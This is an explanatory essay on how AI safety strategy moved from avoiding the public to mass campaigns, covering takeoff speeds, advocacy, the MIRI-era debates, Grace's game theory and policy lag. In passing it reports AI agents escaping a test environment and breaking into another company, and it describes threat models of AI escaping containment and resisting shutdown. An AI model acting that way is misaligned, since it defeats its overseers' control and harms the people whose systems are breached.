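# Public opinion in AI safety strategy: from avoiding the public to mass campaigns

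## Takeoff, public opinion and policy: the background

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some people in the field worry most about catastrophes in which AI systems escape human control or help someone kill on a very large scale. For years they talked almost only to researchers, company executives and officials. The field "excluded the public by design", according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI policy. The field now recruits from the public, commissions polls, and trains video makers to explain the risk on TikTok and YouTube. Researchers also test messages on ordinary people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), for example, studies how to talk about AI risk in ways that mobilise the public.

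Whether the shift from avoiding the public to mass campaigns makes sense depends on how much time the public would have to react to dangerous AI, and on whether its reaction can lead to an enforced law.

### Catastrophe and the speed of takeoff

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe one way AI could pose such a risk. AI companies hand more and more of their research to AI systems, and their staff lose the chance and the skill to catch faults. A misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could then corrupt the training of its successors, or escape the computers meant to contain it and keep running elsewhere. At the extreme, they write, humanity could be marginalized or go extinct. They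 also worry about AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, and about a state or company using a sudden lead in AI to take power.

A small version of the escape has already happened. OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its internal AI agents hacking tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence that containment can fail, but much weaker evidence about extinction. Chan and colleagues call the wider effects of faster AI progress uncertain.

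Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. A fast local takeoff lasts hours to months and happens inside one project, with little outside warning. Suppose a company finishes training a model in early March and sets it to work on the company's own research. By April, the model's successors do in a day what the staff used to do in a quarter. By the end of May, nobody at the company can check or stop the newest system. The company has released nothing in that time, so the public has had nothing to form an opinion about, and the legislature's hearing on AI is not until September.

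A gradual takeoff, which many writers call a slow takeoff, takes years, and increasingly strong systems visibly affect the world along the way. Suppose the same distance takes six years. In the first year, AI agents take over most call-centre work and much junior programming. In the third, an attack run by AI agents shuts a region's hospitals for a week. By the fifth, AI has been a topic in two national elections. The final systems may be just as dangerous as those in the first story, but voters will have had several years of events to react to.

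The words "slow" and "fast" cause confusion because writers measure takeoff differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the two main measures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used clock time: a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth. In his slow takeoff, world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the highest rate the world economy has sustained, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would feel frantic, and Bostrom would probably call it moderate. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, instead calls a takeoff "soft" if it takes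 years or decades and "hard" if it takes anywhere from minutes to months.

The two measures can also diverge. As Sarma and colleagues point out, abilities could leap ahead inside a laboratory before any product reaches the economy, and outsiders would see little of it. On Chan and colleagues' central estimates, if AI took over all AI research and nothing else held it back, progress would run ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's advances at today's speed would take about five weeks. Because that is less than one two-year term of the US Congress, normal policymaking could not keep up, and they conclude that governments must prepare in advance. The two stories above are therefore extremes, and events could combine them, with years of visible change followed by rapid progress that is largely hidden from the public.

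### Inside game and mass advocacy

People who want governments or companies to act on these risks can pursue an inside game or mass advocacy. The inside game means seeking change through experts, officials and company staff, out of public view. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* gives the example of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that hired technical experts away from leading AI companies to test new models, and that other countries then copied. Mass advocacy means seeking change by informing, persuading and organising large numbers of ordinary people. In March 2026, for example, protesters gathered outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic to call for an end to the AI race, and the founder of the US branch of the protest group PauseAI gave a speech.

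The inside game and mass advocacy differ in their audience, not in how radical their requests are. An expert who privately urges a minister to ban superintelligence is playing the inside game, while a volunteer who hands out leaflets asking for labels on AI-made pictures is doing mass advocacy.

The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, makes nearly the same distinction in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from mid-2026. It describes two "funnels" that operate mostly independently. In the first, individual policymakers move from having heard that serious people see a problem, to believing it themselves, to pushing for action, and finally to pushing even when doing so hurts their own interests. In the second, the public makes inaction politically damaging. The essay treats both as necessary but is mostly about the first, which its author works on for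 a living and openly admits to having a stake in. Mass advocates are relying on the second.

### From concern to law

A hypothetical bus driver in Wisconsin tells a pollster in the spring that AI companies should slow down. She means it, because her nephew has lost a job to software and she has read that some scientists fear far worse. In November she votes for the candidate who promises cheaper groceries and electricity. She doesn't know where either candidate stands on AI, and knowing would not have changed her vote.

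Her answer in the spring was an opinion, but it lacked salience, which is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act. In an explainer for Good Authority (2024), the political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison stress that salience is relative because people have limited time and attention, so when they start to care more about one issue, they may care less about another. For the bus driver, AI competes with the price of eggs. Kustov and Dennison add that salience can matter even where it moves few votes, because people who care about an issue are also more likely to contact officials or join protests. However, Dennison (2019) complained in *A review of public issue salience* that political scientists use the concept in underspecified and at times contradictory ways, so anyone who claims that AI has "become salient" should explain how they measured it.

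A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. A leaflet about an AI model could open with job losses, with chatbots that talk to children, or with extinction. *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing, which describes selecting certain parts of a situation and making them "more salient" in a text. Prominence in a text does not guarantee that the issue will matter to people when they vote. Entman's definition also includes the remedy that a frame recommends. A leaflet about children points towards age checks, and one about extinction towards limits on building the most powerful systems. A campaign that picks the more popular frame may therefore get a law that doesn't address its main concern.

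Politicians will notice the bus driver's worry more readily if she belongs to a constituency, meaning a group of voters they can see, count and expect to remember an issue. Political scientists call citizens who care intensely about one subject "issue publics", and Kustov and Dennison use such groups to explain why popular policies fail. Polls in the United States show majority support for gun control, but legislation meets opposition from a smaller number of voters who treat guns as central to their politics and will punish a candidate over them. On AI, a member of Congress might reasonably fear two thousand organised constituents more than a hundred thousand who would say "slow down" if a pollster rang.

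Agenda-setting is influence over which issues lawmakers consider, not over what they decide. If calls from the bus driver and her neighbours lead a committee to hold a hearing on AI, the callers have set the agenda, even if the committee then does nothing or adopts a bill that the industry wrote.

Put in order, these pieces make a chain from a message to a working law:

| Link | What has to happen | How it can break |
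|---|---|---|
| Exposure | People meet a message about AI risk | It reaches only those who already agree |
| Concern | They come to think the risk is real and serious | They find it far-fetched |
| Salience | The issue weighs with them against prices, health care and the rest | They have forgotten it by election day |
| Organised pressure | They vote, call, donate or protest together | Worried people never find one another |
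| Lawmakers' attention | Officials give the issue time | Other business crowds it out |
| Decision | A legislature or agency adopts a rule that bears on the risk | The bill dies, or passes without the parts that mattered |
| Enforcement | An authority applies the rule and punishes breaches | It lacks the staff or the will |

Each link depends on the one before it, so a single break stops the effect. Doubling the number of worried people achieves nothing if none of them ever acts. The chance of success also shrinks with each link. If a campaign had a four-in-five chance at each of the seven links, and the links were independent, it would get through all of them about one time in five. Those numbers are invented, and real links are surely not independent, since a campaign that builds a strong constituency probably improves its chances at every later stage. But they show why a striking result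 at one link, such as a poll, is weak evidence of the final outcome.

Enforcement is easy to overlook. The CeSIA essay warns that the EU's AI Act could lead to no meaningful penalties, even for companies that plainly fail to comply, unless AI risk becomes more salient. It cites the precedent of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that officials have barely enforced. This is an advocate's forecast, but if it is right, public attention has to continue after a law passes, when most campaigns have already declared victory and moved on.

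The chain is also only one route to policy. Ministers sometimes act on expert advice that no voter has heard of, which is the premise of the inside game. A visible accident can have as much effect as a large campaign. Politicians also influence voters, more of whom come to see a subject as pressing when politicians talk about it. Kustov and Dennison describe press coverage and public interest as a chicken-and-egg problem, and they judge that events and social conditions shape the public's priorities more than parties' messages do. A campaign that seems to have raised public concern may therefore have benefited from concern that was already rising.

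### Worry, action and influence

Arguments about mass advocacy often conflate three claims that each need a different kind of evidence: that people are worried about AI, that they will act on the worry, and that policy changes as a result.

A pollster can test the first by asking people, but testing the second requires evidence of behaviour, such as votes, phone calls, donations or attendance at meetings. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay, examines why public concern has not produced matching legislation, and draws part of its answer from a trial by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements. The trial measured how willing British adults were to act on different harms from AI. Willingness is closer to action than an opinion is, but it is still self-reported, and people who say they are willing may not act.

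Testing the third claim requires working out what lawmakers would have done without public pressure. A serious AI accident could frighten the public and, in the same week, convince the officials who brief the minister. A law might then follow the rise in public concern without being caused by it. Public influence can also be missed, because a bill that fails despite public support may still have deterred its opponents from passing something worse.

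Campaigners sometimes keep the claims separate. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause is already popular and that the group's job is to "channel it into action", which acknowledges that popularity does not amount to action. A later Transformer article argues that campaigners have momentum, because Americans overwhelmingly dislike AI's current path and elected officials try to follow the wishes of their voters. That argument leaves out salience and organisation, although the same article quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First saying that whichever organised constituencies show up will shape what Congress passes.

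*From Catastrophic to Concrete* contains a subtler slip. It argues that raising an issue's salience can change policy, but its evidence is that campaigns on civil rights, climate and gun rights put their issues on the political agenda, which is an earlier step than winning a decision. Gun rights is also an odd precedent for anyone whose case rests on majority opinion, because an organised minority has repeatedly beaten the position most Americans support in polls.

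## Why early strategists avoided the public, and how that ended in 2022 and 2023

In the 2000s and 2010s, much of the strategic thinking about catastrophic AI risk came from a small circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also started LessWrong, the discussion site where much of the arguing happened. The case for avoiding the public is scattered across debates, transcripts and comment threads, and participants disputed most of it at the time.

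### The project in the basement

In June 2011 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson at a private event of the trading firm Jane Street Capital. In *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky pictures the purest form of a fast local takeoff, in which advanced AI arrives as a "brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he says he stole. A small team of programmers working in a basement adds some deep insights to the published science and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Each improvement makes the AI better at improving itself, and no other project catches up.

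Yudkowsky expected one AI project to cross a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans while everyone else was still working with ordinary human brains. Chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas as human ones, and the two lines split only about five million years ago, yet chimpanzees contribute nothing to science. A small change in design had apparently produced a huge change in power. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to reach the AI threshold. Speed would add to the project's advantage, since a machine that thought like a person but a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

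If that forecast is right, the outcome depends on whether the winning team has worked out how to make its system safe, not on public opinion. A strategist should therefore work on that problem, recruit the few people able to help, and perhaps try to be the winning team. At the debate, Yudkowsky said that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs.

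Yudkowsky acknowledged that his pessimism depended heavily on his forecast. Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* records a 2013 meeting where three outsiders questioned MIRI's plans: Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky told them that he didn't expect AI disasters of gradually increasing size, which people could plot on neat charts, and that he would be "much more optimistic of our civilization handling it well" if he did.

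The forecast also shaped how MIRI judged its outreach. In *MIRI strategy*, a LessWrong thread from 2013, a user asked why the institute had never made a pamphlet or video to persuade ordinary people. A twenty-minute conversation had persuaded the user, who thought convincing a million people must be easier than building a safe AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, replied that pamphlets work for wells in Africa but not for MIRI's mission, because the ideas are too unfamiliar and the harm too distant. MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet, which "accomplished nothing". He guessed that five successes would take about 1,000 pamphlets for wells and 100,000 for self-improving AI. Yudkowsky's early appeals to the public had mostly attracted people who liked future technology. He had therefore turned to writing about clear thinking in general, including a Harry Potter novel, and found those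 readers more likely to do something useful.

Muehlhauser judged outreach by how many recruits it produced. By that measure, a leaflet that leaves ten thousand people mildly worried has achieved nothing. The measure is reasonable if the outcome depends on a few brilliant researchers, but badly wrong if it depends on voters. Others in the thread saw weaknesses in his evidence. One failed pamphlet is a poor guide to pamphlets in general, and Yudkowsky's failure to convince many people around 2001 was a poor guide to what he could do in 2013.

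Hanson had a deeper objection to the basement scenario. He thought intelligence consists of many small pieces that many groups develop in many places, so no single group gets far ahead. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, and Hanson said the result probably meant little. A commenter on the post took a middle position, rejecting the basement scenario but citing the US National Security Agency as evidence that a secretive organisation can get ahead and stay ahead.

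That commenter's view has held up well. The strongest systems came from companies with enormous data centres and products used by hundreds of millions of people, so the public has had years to see AI and form opinions about it. But a famous company can still keep its best model unreleased for months. The basement argument therefore fails as a reason to ignore the public in the years before a takeoff, though it still has some force for the final stretch.

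### Waiting for a fire alarm

Even a visible danger may not move people. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) opens with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke slowly entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors feigning apathy. Each person looks calm while checking whether the others are worried, so everyone sees a room full of calm people.

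A fire alarm solves this problem, and it does so without being good evidence of a fire. Smoke under a door is better evidence. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky's argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, then runs as follows:

1. People hold back from acting on AI risk mostly because they fear looking foolish.
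2. They would lose that fear only if there were a sign that everybody recognised, and knew that everybody else recognised.
3. Until AGI actually exists, experts will be able to explain away every sign of it.
4. So no sign will make alarm socially acceptable in time.

Most of the essay defends the third step. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky reasoned that if the people closest to a breakthrough fail to foresee it, others are unlikely to do better. He also described a panel of eminent AI researchers who had just agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years, and two of them offered tentative answers. One named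 a high score on the Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then 50 to 60%. Within months a system reached about 70%, close to the panellist's limit but still below it.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay for researchers who wanted to put off safety work, and he said little in it about campaigns. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his warning about people who do not act until it is too late to help much. But the essay also discouraged planning around a public awakening. Yudkowsky wrote that any general panic would be a coincidence, "set off by a Hollywood movie", and would concern trivial dangers. Amodei had held the opposite view in 2013. When Yudkowsky described the theory that a "watershed moment" would one day make everyone take AI seriously, Amodei replied that he had offered that theory himself.

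Readers found gaps in the argument of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. One commenter pointed out that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to from childhood, so it might help to pick a milestone in advance and train people to respond to it. Another suggested that an "AI Chernobyl", a serious accident with a limited system, could change public attitudes at once. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni later suggested watching for "canaries", early achievements that would show AGI was getting close. A critic in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that canaries are useful only if they come well before AGI.

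The second step is arguably the weak one. If an alarm works because it is public, enough respected experts can raise one by saying together that they are frightened, without waiting for an event in the outside world. Yudkowsky came close to this idea when he listed "respectable luminaries" openly joining the cause among the developments that might change the situation.

As of 2026, the essay's record is mixed. Experts still disagree about how near AGI is, as it predicted, and no sign has settled the question. But its forecast about the film was wrong, because the wave of alarm in 2023 followed a chatbot and statements by scientists, and much of it was about extinction. Yudkowsky had also imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI pointing out that no AI could hold "a truly sensible conversation with a human". One later commenter observed that ChatGPT seemed to do so, and asked whether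 that made it an AGI. Many people did react to the warning signs, which fits the researcher Matthew Barnett's later complaint that strategists had underrated society's response.

### Hype and the race to build first

Some people feared that publicity would make AGI more dangerous. In a 2017 discussion among people worried about AI, one participant reasoned that AGI was safer while the public associated it with the *Terminator* films and laughed. If people began to think that whoever built it first could take over the world, governments and companies would race to build it, leaving safety research less time to catch up. The participant wasn't sure the argument was right. Others replied that campaigners would be drawing attention to AGI's risks rather than its power, and that frightened leaders might cooperate as easily as compete. Someone else thought the question didn't matter because LessWrong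 users couldn't change mainstream opinion anyway.

A related fear was that public work on AI safety would reveal technical secrets. At the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser said the substantive disagreement was less about whether to engage academics than about whether researchers could work on AI safety in public at all, because knowledge of how to build a safe AI is partly knowledge of how to build an AI. Karnofsky hypothesised that serious cooperation tends to follow once people recognise a technology as dangerous, and he wanted someone to check this against history.

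There is some evidence that warnings about AI sped up its development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI by interesting many people in it, helping the AI company DeepMind get funded and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, but the history is broadly plausible. If so, the damage came from persuading investors and gifted engineers, who, unlike most of the public, can start a laboratory when they learn that AI could be immensely powerful. The fear of speeding up AI was therefore at least as strong a reason to avoid the inside game as to avoid mass advocacy. It also became much less relevant after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because by then the industry was generating all the hype it needed.

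### Keeping AI researchers friendly

If a few laboratories will build the decisive systems, their staff must want to make those systems safe, and they are more likely to listen to the safety community if they trust it. Campaigning for slower progress puts that trust at risk. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, predicted that pushing for regulation would fail because everyone likes science, jobs and cures. He also predicted that it would lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

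Byrnes's remark comes from Grace (2022), *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which also has the best replies to it. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, disliked people calling such campaigning "defection", as though it broke a bargain. She argued that researchers have no right to endanger the world, and that a deal in which the safety side keeps quiet while the other side builds what it likes is hardly cooperation. Many researchers were worried themselves, and the median respondent in her surveys put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10%. She allowed that laboratories might retaliate, but thought people should then say "we might get punished", a prediction they can check, instead of treating restraint as a matter of loyalty.

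Her other reply matters more for mass advocacy. Even if the safety community must avoid offending the laboratories, most people don't belong to that community. Teachers, unions and churches have no friendships with AI researchers to protect, so they are free to campaign. The worry about offending friends is a good reason for some people to stay quiet, but it was a mistake to treat it as a reason for everybody.

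### The Terminator dispute

In the 1984 film *The Terminator*, a military computer network called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. For years the public's picture of AI risk came from this film, which people who worked on the risk found maddening. They feared that officials and scientists would think their concerns came from films too.

On Sam Harris's podcast in 2018, Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about AI risk. He added that nobody sensible thought computers would spontaneously develop a wish to hurt people. Kelsey Piper, who covered AI risk for Vox, made a similar point on the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021, after the host, Matt Yglesias, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the threat was real. Piper answered that AI risk didn't look much like *Terminator* and that science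 fiction had damaged work on it, because people imagined that "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity" and found the idea ridiculous.

In 2022 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, objected that this gets the films wrong. A character in the first one explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, which includes the clip that Yglesias played, people panic and try to switch Skynet off, and it fights back. Its motive is self-preservation, not the contempt for humanity that AIs show in other stories, such as *The Matrix*. This is close to instrumental convergence, a standard argument in the field that an AI with almost any goal has reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

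skluug went on to argue that the denials were evasive. Yglesias had asked, in effect, whether a rogue AI might really wipe people out, and an advocate who believes so should answer yes. To say "it's not like *Terminator*" and then describe machines exterminating humanity leaves listeners wondering whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. On this account the denials came from fear of ridicule, and they threw away an advantage, since the audience already understood the basic idea. The philosopher Toby Ord had credited the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to win support for asteroid defence.

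Some of the differences are real, and skluug granted several. Time travel is silly but beside the point. The film's war between people and machines is a fair fight, whereas a superintelligence would presumably win without a war, which makes the real risk worse than *Terminator*. Many researchers also expect AI to fail in other ways. Dylan Matthews had made this last point in a Vox article, "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator", which drew on two scenarios by Paul Christiano. But Matthews took the "influence" that AI systems seek in the second scenario to mean persuasion. Christiano explained that he had meant to include control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

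Readers raised a better objection, that people would learn from the film to fear the wrong thing. Most of it is about robots with guns, and only a few minutes concern a computer that resists being switched off. Someone who takes it as a guide will want to keep AI out of robots, but the danger is an intelligence that could act through any computer. Others pointed out that some listeners, such as busy officials, may stop listening at the word "Terminator", and skluug later conceded that calling the denials dishonest had been too idealistic about an audience's patience. But one reader who often explained AI risk to newcomers reported that the comparison rarely hurt and made the danger feel real.

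Piper was plainly wrong about Skynet's motive, and skluug was right. The charge of evasion is harder to support, because "not like *Terminator*" is true if the speaker means the robots and false if the speaker means the extinction. Both sides had only anecdotes about which answer persuades more people, and they had different audiences in mind. Disowning the film made sense for someone who needed the respect of a few hundred experts and officials, but much less sense for someone who wanted millions of people to understand the risk quickly.

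The dispute also shows that people favoured caution in public for contradictory reasons. Those who disowned the film wanted the world to take AI risk more seriously, while the participant in the 2017 discussion hoped the world would keep laughing.

### Grace's essay

By 2022 Yudkowsky's pessimism no longer relied much on the fear of a secret project in a basement. In two posts that Grace quotes, he argued that even if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later, and that within two years of the first dangerous system five other groups would be able to build one. He now feared many projects that nobody could stop, and public pressure seemed as useless against them as it had against a single hidden one.

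In her essay, published on 22 December 2022, Grace described a "quasi-taboo" on the idea of actively slowing AI down, and mocked the double standard behind it. People who had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence dismissed slowing AI as unrealistic because it would involve coordinating a lot of people. She thought slowing AI was probably a good idea and certainly deserved some thought before anyone ruled it out.

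She began with three objections that the blogger Scott Alexander had collected. The first was that slowing AI would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, so reckless ones would win the race. The second was that preventing this would take worldwide coordination, which seemed wildly difficult. The third was that slowing AI would betray friends in the AI labs. Other people had told her that regulators understood too little to help, that delay would only postpone catastrophe by a few years, and that it was practically impossible to convince AI professors of the risk, let alone the public.

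Against the race objection she used some simple game theory. Two players each choose whether to build or to pass. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth ten. That is an arms race, and building is always the better choice. Now suppose that if anyone builds, everything might be destroyed, which costs each player ten. The payoffs to one player are:

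| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | Both pass | You build, they pass | You pass, they build | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Certain | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

At a 50% chance of destruction, each player's best choice is to do what the other does. If the other passes, passing gives 0 and building gives −1. If the other builds, building gives −6 and passing gives −10. The players can therefore settle into racing, or into restraint that neither gains by breaking. Grace's example extends to any chance of destruction *p*. Building alone gives 9 − 20*p*, which falls below zero once *p* passes 45%. Joining a rival who is already building gives −1 − 10*p*, which is better than −10 until *p* reaches 90%. The game is an ordinary arms race below 45%, the outcome depends on trust between 45% and 90%, and nobody should build above 90%.

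These numbers favour racing if the risk is 10%, but Grace said she had invented the payoffs. Losing the whole world is surely more than ten times as bad as bearing the cost of building an AI, and a larger loss lowers the 45% threshold. If each player lost 100 units in the destruction, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. The 90% threshold would not change, because a rival who is already building has created the danger whether or not the other player joins in. In a more detailed model, she gave unsafe AI only a 7% chance of causing doom and assumed a reckless rival racing at full speed. The player's best choice was still to put everything into safety, because half of that work also made the rival's system safer. These models show that "someone else will build it" doesn't settle whether to race, and that what each side believes about the danger can change which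 game they are in, though they don't prove that slowing down is wise.

That last point gave the public a role, because beliefs about danger can spread. Grace had in mind a looser kind of coordination than a treaty. People avoid eating sand without signing an agreement, and they also hold back from valuable technologies, such as human cloning, nuclear energy and the strep A vaccines that US regulators kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. If AI research came to seem disreputable, she wrote, the effect would "trickle into myriad decisions" about jobs, company policies and national laws.

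She doubted that ordinary people were hard to convince. A make-up artist in a Sephora shop had ranted to her about the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago had agreed with her and shown her the book on his front seat. This is thin evidence, as she more or less admitted, but like Muehlhauser's pamphlet, it came from talking to members of the public. Karnofsky had made a similar argument about politicians in 2013. Yudkowsky then believed that the government could grasp the danger of engineered viruses but not of nanotechnology, and that AI was "just beyond them". Karnofsky strongly disagreed, and said it was not that hard to get powerful people's backing once a technology seemed relevant to national security.

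Grace was least convincing on regulation. She answered the worry that frightened voters would demand the wrong rules by arguing that even clumsy rules slow things down, because obstructing an activity takes less understanding than making it run well. That argument works if any delay is enough, but not if the rules restrict chatbots and school software while the most dangerous research continues inside laboratories.

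### Two public letters

ChatGPT had appeared three weeks before Grace's essay, and within months the systems that strategists had discussed in private were ordinary household products. The essay should therefore not get all the credit for ending the taboo. It gave worried people reasons to speak up when far more of the public was ready to listen.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused. Yudkowsky, who had written the fire alarm essay, declined to sign because he thought the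 letter's proposal was too weak. He now appealed to a mass readership, writing in *Time* magazine that the world should shut down the development of advanced AI altogether. MIRI also later made public communication a priority.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had just left Google to speak freely. An introductory note explained that it can be hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. This was almost exactly what Yudkowsky had said a fire alarm does, and he had thought nothing would do it for AI. Plenty of researchers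 still thought the fear absurd, but a politician or journalist who brought up extinction after May 2023 could point to the signatures and no longer had to feel foolish.

The letters also tested whether speaking out would alienate the safety community's allies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the March letter, but all three signed the May statement. They were evidently willing to say publicly that AI might kill everyone, but less willing to endorse a demand that they stop. So Byrnes's fear was too broad, though it may still apply to campaigns that ask the laboratories for major concessions, such as PauseAI, which was founded that spring.

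### Had it worked too soon?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, was somewhat uneasy about the outreach and suggested in mid-2023 that it might have succeeded too early. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away, but the people he spoke to outside the field were getting the impression that it was close. He feared that by 2028 the public would have seen the benefits of AI and some of its ordinary harms, but nothing close to a catastrophe. The scare of 2023 would then look silly, politicians who had staked their reputations on it would be embarrassed, and society would be hardest to persuade to act just as the real danger began.

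He said the outreach might prove necessary, and he did not think it had been a mistake. He wanted advocates to admit that nobody knew the date and to plan for a backlash. He also wanted them to stop antagonising researchers who worked on present harms such as bias, because those researchers might well look right in the end.

One reader replied that even if the most dangerous systems were decades off, AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so few people would feel that the warnings had been false alarms. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another reader was more pessimistic, expecting that most impressive products would be useful, people would grow comfortable with them, and politicians would lose interest.

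At the end of 2026, the first reader looks closer to the truth about the technology, because the subject is now hard to dismiss as a passing scare of 2023. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into another company's systems, and researchers now make numerical estimates of what happens when AI takes over AI research.

The more pessimistic reader was partly right about politicians. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the same month Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. It is hard to tell how much of this was a backlash, since a new US administration, rivalry with China and the hope of investment all favoured the same shift. It is also too early to rule out what Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, because in 2023 Hinton was saying that the danger might be five to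 twenty years off, and the earliest of those dates is 2028.

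## What a gradual takeoff changes about the value of public pressure

In Yudkowsky's basement scenario, the public hears about dangerous AI when it is too late to change the outcome. In a gradual takeoff, people encounter weaker systems years earlier, and if lawmakers respond to their worry quickly enough, laws are in place before the most dangerous systems are built.

Years of exposure can also make people less alarmed, as Ó hÉigeartaigh feared in 2023. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who thought a slow takeoff was safer overall, pointed out that a society that depends on AI will be reluctant to switch it off. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb checked whether it might ignite the atmosphere because there was one obvious moment to check. A company that releases a slightly stronger model every few months may never have an equally obvious moment to check for danger.

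### Alarm, lag and the last useful decision

The policy lag is the time between public alarm and a rule that some authority enforces. Public pressure can prevent a harm through law only if this lag is shorter than the time between the alarm and the last decision that could still prevent the harm.

T depends on the policy. A rule about who may train the most powerful models is useful until someone trains a dangerous one or a rival state steals it. A duty to report accidents may stay useful for longer. L varies at least as much. The US president signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it, and most of its duties began later.

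A legislature may not act even if it has enough time, but campaigners can influence both T and L. They can lengthen T by alarming people earlier or slowing the technology down, and shorten L by drafting a bill and finding sponsors before the crisis. A legislature can also pass a rule in advance that takes effect when AI reaches a specified ability, which leaves little to debate at that point.

### A two-year lag in numbers

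METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, about three and a half working days. If the trend holds, the time horizon will double about 6.7 times in two years, growing roughly 100-fold. A legislature that became alarmed today and took two years to act would finish when models could do tasks of some 2,700 hours, or about sixteen months of one person's work.

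The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave about 131 days for the period since 2023 and 197 days for the whole record.

| Doubling time | Growth in task length over a six-month lag | Over one year | Over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 131 days | 3-fold | 7-fold | 48-fold |
| 197 days | 2-fold | 4-fold | 13-fold |

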